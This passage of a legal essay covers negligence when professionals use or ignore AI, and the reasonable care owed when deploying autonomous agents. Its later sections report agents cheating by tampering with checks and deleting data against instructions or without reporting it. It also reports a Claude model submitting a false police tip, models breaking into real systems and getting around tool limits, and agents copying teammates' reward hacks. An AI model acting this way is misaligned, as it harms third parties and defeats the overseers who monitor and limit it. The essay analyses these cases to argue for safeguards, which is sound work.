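Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare penalties shows how these ideas apply to a document not written for a court. Besides the invented books and the misused article, the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the contract price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence the Finance Department gave to a Senate hearing.

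Generative AI was a poor tool for completing citations unless someone looked up each result. If a junior employee could look up a reference for A$20 (an invented figure), the refund would have paid for almost 4,900 lookups, far more than a report like this needs. Even a modest loss to the department would justify checks this cheap. Reading each source to see whether it supported the text would have cost more, so Deloitte could reasonably have started with the sources for its main findings and for the summary of the court case.

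Jack Castonguay, an accounting academic quoted by CFO Dive, said that firms must review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This is good advice for checking a report's argument, but it may be too lenient for the footnotes, because the books an intern cites usually exist, while AI can invent them.

A revised version of the report, dated 26 September 2025, made "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", according to the employment department's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025). On 3 February 2026 the department replaced that version too, to make what it described only as "identified corrections". If those included more bad references, Deloitte had not checked the whole document even after the first errors became public, which would be harder to excuse than the original mistake.

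## When failing to use AI is negligent

According to Legal Futures, the UKJT's barristers conclude that professionals may be liable for not using AI if a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it for the task. As with careless use of AI, a court would rely on professional guidance and expert evidence. The failure must also have caused someone a foreseeable loss.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the barristers' three examples of professionals who could face a negligence claim. A radiologist does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions that are too many for people to examine one by one. A solicitor does not advise a client that AI-assisted software might help to review a large volume of documents.

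All three are hypothetical. The Law Gazette reports that the barristers found no sign that English courts have yet applied negligence law to harm from AI failures. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026) takes the view that professionals are not yet generally required to use AI.

### What a claimant would have to prove

If a radiologist working without AI missed a tumour and the patient sued, the patient would need to show that AI software was more accurate at finding tumours, that it was available at a reasonable cost, that a reasonable radiologist or hospital would have known this, and that using it would have avoided the harm.

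A good test score does not prove that an AI system will be accurate in a particular case. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that software can be more accurate than the average doctor without being more accurate than the doctor who read a given scan. It may also perform badly on patients who were rare in its training data. Berz cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two thirds of critical injuries.

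The argument about individual skill is the weaker of the two. The standard in negligence law is what a reasonably competent radiologist would do. Radiologists cannot know in advance which scans they will misread, so they have to decide from averages, as they do when they choose a drug based on a trial. An exceptionally good radiologist could argue that the software would add nothing, but would need figures for their own error rate. The argument about unusual patients is stronger, because a hospital can ask before buying whether the developer tested the software on people like its own patients.

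The relevant comparison is also between radiologists who use the software and those who don't, rather than between radiologists and the software. Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes. This finding supports consulting the software but not deferring to it.

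Introducing AI involves compliance costs as well as the price of the software. According to Berz, the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. Individual radiologists can rarely buy an AI system themselves, so a patient would have a better claim against the hospital for not providing one. Neither the radiologist nor the hospital has a duty to use a device that lacks regulatory approval, since using it could itself be negligent.

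Someone must also follow up the false alarms. Berz illustrates a common reasoning error with a test that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Out of every 1,000 women, the test would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 89. A hospital using software with these error rates would have to investigate about 98 alarms to find 9 cancers. That may well be worth doing, but the hospital must account for the cost of those investigations.

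The auditor's case is easier to prove. If people cannot examine every transaction, the software can be worth using even if it is no better than an auditor. It has to improve on leaving most transactions unexamined by enough to justify its price and the work of following up what it flags.

It must also have been possible for a reasonable professional to know that the tool was better, which is difficult when a system is opaque. Doctors seldom know the details of a drug trial, but they can rely on the drug having met clear standards. Berz thinks that regulatory approval of AI devices offers much less assurance, and concludes that a tool's better statistics do not by themselves create a duty to use it. The duty would arise only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors can find out what it is for,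 what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, an earlier version of the argument, also mentions lawyers who use software to assess litigation risk and investment advisers who use financial analysis tools.

If everyone waits for endorsement, a whole profession may be slow to adopt something useful, as the tug owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*. English judges can find negligence in such a case. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital for tests. An expert defended that decision, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because the danger was unlikely but potentially disastrous. A hospital that ignored strong published evidence for a cheap, approved tool therefore could not safely rely on NICE's silence.

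At present, most doctors who work without AI could point to a responsible body of colleagues who do the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats failing to use medical AI as not yet negligent because using it is not yet customary.

Even a patient who proves all this must show that using the software would have changed the outcome. Clyde & Co notes that it may be hard to reconstruct what the AI would have produced if used properly. Even if the AI had raised a correct alert, the radiologist might have dismissed it.

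### Considering, using and following a tool

A professional may have to consider an AI tool without having to use it, or use it without having to follow its answer. The UKJT's solicitor only has to tell the client that software is worth considering. The radiologist and the auditor may have to use it, but none of the three has to accept what the AI produces.

The duty to consider a tool will usually arise first, because looking into one takes little effort. Medical law already has a similar duty under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* notes that under *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), doctors need not mention alternatives they think unreasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports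 that judgement. By analogy, a doctor who has looked into an AI tool and reasonably rejected it need not offer it. A doctor who has never heard of a widely used tool could not rely on this exception, because they have made no judgement about the tool.

Berz argues that once a tool meets the three conditions, doctors should normally use it and must explain why if they do not. Good reasons would include that the tool was unavailable, that the developer had not designed it for this kind of patient, or that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

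Berz adds that doctors have a duty to follow the tool's answer only if they can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave it, for example from a map of the areas of a scan that most influenced the answer. This condition is debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, without knowing exactly how. If the evidence for an AI tool were as good, the lack of an explanation would be a weaker reason to disregard its answer.

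A doctor can respond to an AI alert without accepting it. Looking again at the flagged part of a scan or asking a colleague takes minutes and does not require knowing how the software reached its answer. Courts will probably find it easier to impose a duty to check an alert than a duty to agree with it. Agreeing can itself be careless, for instance if the software's map highlights an area that has nothing to do with the suspected disease.

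### How mock jurors judge doctors who override AI

American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how the public judges doctors who use AI. Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two imaginary cases against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

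In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Only a third sided with the patient when they were told both that the AI had missed the bleed and how often its all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right and have more sympathy for radiologists once they know it is not.

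A 2026 study by the same team tested whether jurors would be less likely to blame a radiologist who overrode a correct alert if the radiologist had read the scan twice. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert, 75% found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second reading did not help the patient, so the jurors were apparently giving credit for the effort. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

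A third experiment concerned treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whom a chemotherapy dose had harmed. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

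| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Having the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the two effects largely cancelled out, so participants rated doctors who accepted the advice about the same as those who rejected it. Even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. The pattern matches an earlier experiment with 2,000 Americans by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

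Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague who rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). This result is more relevant to England than the American ones, because English judges decide clinical negligence cases using expert evidence and without a jury.

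None of these experiments tested liability for not having AI. In the 2025 study, the participants who read nothing about AI were not told that the hospital could have bought a tool that would have found the bleed. Tacconelli and colleagues described a hospital that already used AI and left open whether hospitals should adopt it.

### A document review with three weeks left

Suppose a solicitor has three weeks to review a client's 400,000 emails for a case in the Business and Property Courts, the English courts for large commercial disputes. The client is suing a supplier over faulty pumps. Twenty reviewers, each reading 50 emails an hour for eight hours a day, can read 120,000 in 15 working days, so the solicitor has them read only the emails that contain certain keywords. Nobody reads an email in which the supplier's engineer writes that "the blue ones run hot", because it contains none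 of the keywords. The client settles for far less than it would have accepted if it had known about the email.

AI software could have ranked all 400,000 emails by relevance. As with the auditor, the software hardly needs to outperform the reviewers, because nobody was going to read the other 280,000 emails. If it cost £20,000, that would be far less than the £120,000 for 2,400 hours of reading at £50 an hour. The solicitor also could not easily claim not to know about such software, because parties in these courts are asked on the disclosure form to consider it and to explain a decision not to use it, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents.

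If the solicitor never mentioned the software, the client has a good case that this was careless. The case would be much weaker if the solicitor had recommended the software and the client had refused to pay for it. If the software had ranked the email 300th and nobody had opened it, the carelessness would lie in ignoring the result. If the software had ranked it 300,000th, the solicitor would probably not be liable, provided the software had first done well on a sample of these emails.

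The client can run the software on the same archive to test whether it would have found the email. But an expert who already knows which email matters could easily write instructions that find it, so a fair test would use instructions that the solicitor might have written at the time.

### Exposed either way

Before the UKJT's statement, Vos (2024) warned in *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* that doctors might be as liable for not using an available AI tool as for using it wrongly. A hospital that doesn't use AI risks a claim that the software would have found a tumour, while one that does risks its doctors following bad advice, as in the Pakistani trial. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claim in which the use of AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

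Organisations face less of a dilemma over whether to use AI than Vos's title suggests, because negligence law requires reasonable care rather than correct answers. Where responsible professionals disagree about a tool, *Bolam* can protect both those who use it and those who do not. The dilemma is most severe in a situation Vos foresaw, where people cannot check a system's work or checking it would take too much time or money. Ignoring a system known to be better may then be careless, but an organisation could not supervise it by reading its output and would have to test it on cases with known answers instead.

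Vos also asked how anyone could decide that using a 99% accurate system is careful but using a 95% accurate one is not. The answer depends partly on the alternative. A system that is right 95% of the time may be a sensible choice if people are right 90% of the time, unless its mistakes are much more harmful than theirs.

The juror experiments suggest that doctors have a reason to agree with AI even when they doubt it. If they gave in to every false alarm, patients would have needless tests, and the hospital would lose the benefit of a second opinion. However, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an NHS study of chest X-rays, found that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They knew the patient's history and could see earlier images, and the software took neither into account.

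Written records only partly ease this dilemma. According to Mandagere, the UKJT suggests that a court may interpret the evidence in the claimant's favour if a professional should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability but did not. But Berz notes that the judge in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012) declined to do this over a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A missing record will therefore harm a defendant more in a profession whose rules require one, as the RICS standard does for surveyors.

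An organisation that decides against a tool should record the evidence it considered, its reasons and when it will review the decision, since tools change quickly. The record proves that someone made a decision, but not that the reasons were good. If the solicitor had recorded only that the software was too expensive, the client's lawyers would compare the software's price with the £120,000 spent on reviewers.

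The Federation of State Medical Boards advises doctors to record why they depart from an AI recommendation. The software may well have logged its alert even if a doctor leaves out the note for fear that it will help the patient's lawyers.

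## Reasonable care when an AI agent acts without review

An AI agent that decides refund claims or pays invoices may act before anyone checks its decision, whereas a lawyer can read every case cited in a brief before filing it.

No reported judgment appears to have decided how much care an organisation must take when it lets an AI agent act without review. The chatbot rulings come closest, because nobody at Air Canada or the German beauty clinic read the answers before customers did. But those rulings concern statements rather than actions, and they contain little about what precautions the companies should have taken. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit left open whether an agent's developer could be liable in tort. Lawyers therefore have to predict the standard from older cases about contractors, employees and machines.

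### Whether the duty moves or the task stays with a person

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and reviewing output is only one way to take it. A bakery cannot taste every loaf, so a customer who finds glass in one will ask how the bakery chose and maintained its machines and dealt with earlier complaints. Similarly, an organisation that does not review each of an agent's decisions still chooses the model, sets its permissions, monitors its results and decides when to stop it. People make these choices before and after the agent acts, with time to think. The duty of care then applies to those choices, and a court can ask whether they were reasonable.

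This argument depends on such decisions controlling the risk well enough. They often do with human staff, partly because different people make different mistakes. An agent that has misunderstood a rule may misapply it in every case until someone stops it.

The opposing view is that organisations must not delegate some acts at all. This is already binding law in places. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Professional guidance can also prohibit delegation. California's guidance for lawyers, for example, prohibits letting an agent file court documents on its own.

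Some of these prohibitions exist because a person is entitled to another person's judgment, an objection that a more accurate agent would not remove. Others exist because the harm could be severe and permanent. In those cases the two views nearly agree, because a court could find that delegating the task was itself careless if no choice of model, limit or monitoring would bring the expected harm down to a tolerable level. Both concerns are serious when an agent decides whether to cut off a household's electricity, but neither has much force when it decides on a £50 refund.

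*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), similarly recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful when someone checks its work but unacceptable when no one does.

### Choosing the model

Anyone who hires an independent contractor must take reasonable care to choose a competent one. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a cricket club hired a stunt team for a pyrotechnic display, and an explosion badly injured a volunteer who was helping the team. The team had no public liability insurance and no written safety plan. The Court of Appeal held the club liable because it had not taken enough care in choosing the team. A court could similarly ask an organisation that deploys an AI agent what it found out before choosing the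 model.

There is now public evidence of how AI agents behave. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the check on the agent's work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

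A well-known supplier is not much of a guarantee that a model won't cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also varied between models from the same supplier. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came out within a week of each other and cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs respectively.

These figures would help a claimant show that the choice of model mattered and that a buyer could easily have found this out. They do not give the error rate of any particular deployment. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a retailer cannot tell how closely they resemble refund claims, and an agent can make many mistakes without cheating. An organisation that chose its model in 2025 could also argue, as the hospital did in *Roe*, that a court should not judge it by later knowledge.

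The comparison with hiring a contractor is weakest on track records. A contractor who has done a job well several times will probably do it well again, whereas agents are less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two collections of tests, and found that agents able to do a task often failed when they repeated it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the study scores its consistency on that task as

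(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. A buyer who watched the second agent do the task once would most likely see it succeed, and would learn little about how often it fails.

Over the 24 months that study covers, accuracy improved much faster than reliability. The scores are not a guide to today's best models, because the most recent ones tested date from mid-2026 and their makers have since replaced several of them. One set of tests simulated customer service, with agents that could issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules across all the models, though the newest models broke the rules much less often. A retailer that tests its refund agent only once on each kind of claim has not done enough, because agents are known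 to handle the same task differently from one run to the next.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name, whereas a contractor remains the same firm after the contract begins. Care in selecting a model therefore includes finding out whether the supplier will give notice of updates and whether the organisation can keep using the older version.

### Limiting what the agent can do

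In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a servant girl of about thirteen to fetch his loaded gun. Someone removed the priming first, at his request, but the gun still went off when the girl playfully pointed it at a child, who lost an eye. The man was liable because he could have had the charge taken out. The case is an early example of what American lawyers call negligent entrustment, letting someone have a dangerous thing they are likely to misuse.

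Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent actions that instructions alone may not. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever its instructions. An organisation can usually remove a permission in minutes, so it would struggle to defend keeping one that the task did not need.

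The best-documented example comes from a developer's own testing. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip through the police form there. The page gave no description of the killer, but the tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

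Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but wrote that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden acts protects only against the acts its author thought of. A careful organisation would instead permit only what the task needs. In this test, that might have meant letting the agent fill in forms on copies of websites, with no way to send anything to the real ones.

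An organisation also has to check that the limits it believes it has placed on an agent actually exist. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Someone needed to try reaching the internet from inside the test environment before testing began.

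Spending limits work the same way. If the payment system rejects any refund above £200 and stops the agent after £20,000 in a day, the agent can wrongly pay out at most £20,000 a day, whatever causes the failure. The cap does not protect customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

Unlike the gun in *Dixon*, which was dangerous in one obvious way, an AI agent can look for ways around a precaution. Anthropic found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool, and working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. An organisation that sets limits should therefore have someone try to defeat them, and should treat a blocked attempt as a warning rather than as proof of safety.

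### Approval for acts nobody can undo

Some agents need permissions that are dangerous however narrowly the organisation defines them, such as a payments agent's permission to send money. For large or irreversible acts, the organisation can require a person's approval before the agent acts, much as a hospital requires a junior doctor to consult a senior one.

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the baby's oxygen readings were wrong. He asked a more senior doctor to check the X-ray, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had met the standard of care by asking for help, but the senior had been negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's blindness.) A manager who approves an agent's payment without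 looking at it would be in the senior doctor's position.

Agents are less good than the junior doctor in *Wilsher* at knowing when to ask. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. In the customer service tests, newer models had become better at reporting higher confidence when they had succeeded than when they had failed. In the other set of tests, which involved web browsing and several steps of reasoning, they had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest were worse. An organisation should therefore set its own rule for which acts need approval, rather than leave the agent to decide. For example, the rule could be that a person must approve any payment above £5,000, any payment to a new account and any deletion of customer records.

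The approval step must also be part of the system that carries out the action. The same paper mentions that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If a bank will not release a payment until an employee enters a code, the agent cannot skip that step by mistake.

Approval loses its value when people give it all day. An employee who sees 300 requests and has never had to refuse one will soon approve them by reflex, and experiments on automation bias suggest that training would not fully prevent this. A court would probably be more persuaded by a ten-minute review of each of five large payments than by a click on "approve" for all 300 requests.

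### Records and samples

For most of an agent's acts, an organisation has to rely on checking afterwards. The law on maintaining machinery gives some idea of what this involves. In *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins & Sons* (1970), a lorry killed a man after its brakes failed on a hill. A brake pipe had corroded in a place nobody could see without removing the pipe. The owners had regularly inspected the visible part, and neither the manufacturer nor the government advised removing the pipe. A majority of the House of Lords still held the owners liable, because they had offered no evidence about the lorry's history, such as whether it had carried anything unusually corrosive. Owners who wanted to rely on a routine inspection had to show that nothing called for a more thorough one.

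An organisation defending an agent would also need logs showing what the agent did, which version was running and what permissions it had. Anthropic found the false police tip by reviewing stored records of its models' work. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. An automated search of about 141,000 records had missed a set that included it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these as showing signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged records.

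A log can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Luckily, they had treated the tip as spam, but a log that nobody read for two months would not have stopped detectives from acting on it. The evidence suggests that reading the logs would often catch such problems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents that exceeded their instructions or misled their users, includes five incidents in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all five. These incidents are also a reason to take the log from the systems the agent acts on. An agent's summary of its own work may be false, unlike a mechanic's service record, which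 is normally honest.

#### A refund agent that gets worse overnight

Suppose a retailer's agent decides 2,000 refund claims a day. All the figures are invented. The agent normally refuses 1% of the claims wrongly, which costs each of those customers £50. An update to the model raises this to 6%. Another 100 customers a day lose £50 each, or £5,000 in total. (A customer who is owed a refund can claim it in contract however careful the retailer was. The example is about what care would look like.)

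Every evening the retailer's staff read 100 of the day's claims, picked at random, and raise an alarm if they find four or more wrongful refusals. After the update, the probability of finding no more than three is

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3,

which is about 14%. The sample therefore catches the change on the first day about 86% of the time, and misses it two days running only about 2% of the time. On a normal day there is a false alarm about 2% of the time, or roughly seven days a year.

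The retailer can change these figures by changing what it reads and when it reacts. Suppose the agent normally refuses 400 of 2,000 daily claims, 20 of them wrongly. After the update it refuses 500, 120 of them wrongly, so errors are much more common among refusals than among claims in general.

| Daily check | Catches the change on day one | False alarm on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims, alarm at four errors | 86% | 2% |
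| 100 claims, alarm at three errors | 94% | 8% |
| 100 claims, alarm at four errors, staff miss a fifth of errors | 71% | 1% |
| 100 refusals, alarm at twelve errors | Over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Reading only the refusals is far more effective for the same amount of work, although it would not reveal refunds that the agent wrongly paid. The rise from 400 refusals a day to 500 is itself a warning. The retailer could notice it just by counting refusals, and failing to count them would be hard to defend.

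Reasonable care also depends on when claims are checked. If reading a claim costs £3, the daily sample costs about £110,000 a year. Sampling 100 claims on one day a week would cost about £16,000, but a bad update would run for about five days on average instead of just over one, costing customers an extra £20,000 or so. By Hand's formula, the daily sample is worth its extra cost only if there are about five or more bad updates a year. A retailer that knows when updates arrive can read 100 claims a day for the first few days after each one, and fewer in between. The comparison with machinery fails here because a brake pipe corrodes slowly enough for inspection at regular intervals to make sense, while an agent can change completely overnight.

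A sample of all claims may also miss a failure that affects only a few customers. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates the odds for a hypothetical system that should fail in fewer than 5% of cases. The system fails in 2% of cases for most people but in 15% for a group that makes up 1% of them. A random check of 400 cases would pass this system 85% of the time. A random sample would need about 31,200 cases to vouch for the small group. Sampling that group separately would take far fewer, but somebody must first think of it. For the refund agent, claims in other languages or from customers without a receipt would be obvious places to start.

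### Stopping and repairing

In *Hudson v Ridge Manufacturing* (1957), an employee tripped up his colleagues for fun for years. The foreman told him off many times, but the employer did nothing more, and the employee eventually injured a disabled man. The employer was liable for failing to stop behaviour it knew about, if necessary by dismissing him. An organisation that responds to an agent's repeated errors by adding another line to its instructions is doing much the same as the foreman.

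Stopping one agent that cheats may not end the problem if it has been working with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work and could cheat to pass an automated check. Among those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, at 70% compared with 32%.

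These experiments gave agents an easy opportunity to cheat, so the rates of cheating will not carry over to ordinary work. They do show that an organisation should check what an agent has left behind for others, including shared notes and memory, before it declares the problem solved. They also undermine a defence based on redundancy, because three agents that check one another's work provide much less assurance than three independent checks if each can see what the others did.

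An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it that evening. But stopping the agent altogether may not be the best response. If the refund retailer handed every claim to staff at £3 each, it would spend £6,000 a day to prevent £5,000 of extra loss. deVadoss points out more generally that withdrawing a failing system raises total cost when the replacement costs more per task than the failures it prevents. A regulator or judge who counted only the agent's failures would miss this added cost.

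The retailer has cheaper options. It could return to the previous version of the model, which would cost almost nothing if it had kept the right to do so. Otherwise, staff could read the 500 daily refusals before the agent sends them. That would cost £1,500 and, if they caught 80% of the errors, save customers £4,800. Once the retailer knew about the errors, leaving the agent running unchanged would be very hard to defend, because a reasonable precaution would have cost much less than the loss.

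The organisation should also review the refusals made since the update and pay the customers it owes. Sampling is acceptable for refunds because the organisation can correct errors this way. A sample finds most errors only after they have happened, so it protects people poorly when the errors can't be corrected, such as when the agent has deleted their medical records.

Anthropic responded to its findings by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained them. A claimant would ask for both figures, because one incident in a million runs suggests a very different standard of care from one in a hundred.

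### Foreseeing the kind of failure but not the act

The UKJT's barristers think a claim may fail if the AI's failure was hard to predict. This defence is tempting when the AI is an agent, because an agent's specific actions can be bizarre. For example, probably nobody at Anthropic predicted a false murder tip.

Under English law, a defendant can be liable for an injury without being able to foresee exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it did not matter that the explosion was unforeseeable, because a burn was the sort of injury to expect from a lamp. By contrast, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of hot liquid, and a minute or two later a chemical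 reaction that nobody knew about threw the liquid over a worker. The employer was not liable, although it could have foreseen a splash.

Whether an agent's act looks more like *Hughes* or *Doughty* depends on how broadly the court describes it. Almost every failure would be foreseeable if the description were "the agent did something unintended", but hardly any would be if it were "the agent reported a sighting to the Philadelphia police". A sensible description points to a precaution. Someone who tells an agent to perform tasks on random webpages can foresee that it will submit invented information through a form, and can prevent this by blocking submissions. The same precaution works whether the form belongs to the police or to a pizza restaurant, though the harm could differ greatly.

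Organisations will also find it increasingly hard to claim that they did not know agents can misbehave. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports in which users describe AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because people don't post about the days when an agent worked. They are still useful evidence of what a reasonable deployer should have expected, just as a file of complaints about a staircase would be even if some were exaggerated.

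*Doughty* would best protect an organisation from liability when the published evidence does not include the kind of failure that occurred. Before Vaid's experiments, for example, a company might reasonably have assumed that showing agents a rejected cheat would teach them not to copy it, but that assumption would be much harder to defend now.

### Authority that expires

Most of these precautions become less effective over time. Tests go out of date, permissions accumulate and the person who read the samples changes jobs. deVadoss proposes that an organisation's authority to run an AI system should lapse unless the organisation renews it. The organisation would record the exact configuration, including the model version, prompts and tools. It would also record the failure rate it claims, how it will monitor the system and what will replace the system if it stops. The authority would end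 on a set date or after a set number of tasks, or earlier if an alarm sounded or the configuration changed.

Aviation offers a precedent, since an American airworthiness certificate remains in effect only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. If a statute or regulation required a similar record for AI systems, deVadoss argues, operating a system after its authority had lapsed could be negligence per se. A court would not have to decide whether the organisation had behaved reasonably, because the record would already contain the standard.

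A system passes one of the proposal's tests if it makes no more than 11 errors in 400 cases, which is enough to show with 97.5% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. The refund agent would almost always pass at its normal error rate of 1%, but after the bad update it would pass only about once in 500 attempts. At £3 a claim, the test would cost £1,200, less than a quarter of what the update costs customers in a day.

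The proposal is not law, and all its data come from simulations. An organisation that failed the test could keep retaking it until it passed. deVadoss simulated 24 renewals in which some of the systems were just bad enough to fail. When the same test was used each time, at least one of those systems passed in 23% of cases. If a developer updated its model every few weeks, the authority would end just as often, and organisations might respond by renewing it without checking the system. Expiry could also cut off a service that people depend on. A claimant would still have to prove that the lapse caused the loss, which would be difficult if the agent worked as well after its authority ended as it had before.

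Even without a statute requiring it, an organisation can set an expiry date on an AI agent's passwords and access keys, so that the agent loses access unless a named person renews them after looking at the latest samples of its work. This would be better evidence of care than a policy requiring an annual review, because the agent stops working if nobody renews its access. But if the named person renewed the keys without opening the samples, a claimant would seek the renewal record as evidence against the organisation.

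## Proving that poor care caused the loss, and dividing the loss

A claimant who proves that an organisation was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the loss. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach. If the complaint is that nobody checked the AI output, the claimant must show that a reasonable check would have caught the error. This is easy to show for Deloitte's invented books, which a quick library search would have exposed. It is harder when the error was subtle, when the system gives different answers on different runs, or when nobody kept a record of what the system did.

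### Whether a check would have caught the error

Human reviewers miss many errors in AI text, so a court cannot assume that a review would have caught the error in dispute. An average catch rate cannot establish this either, because it combines errors that almost everyone notices with errors that almost nobody does. A better test would be to give the document to several competent reviewers who know nothing about the dispute and count how many find that error.

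An organisation cannot escape liability by proving that its staff would only have skimmed the document. In *Bolitho* the House of Lords asked what the absent doctor would have done if she had come, and then whether doing that would have been negligent.

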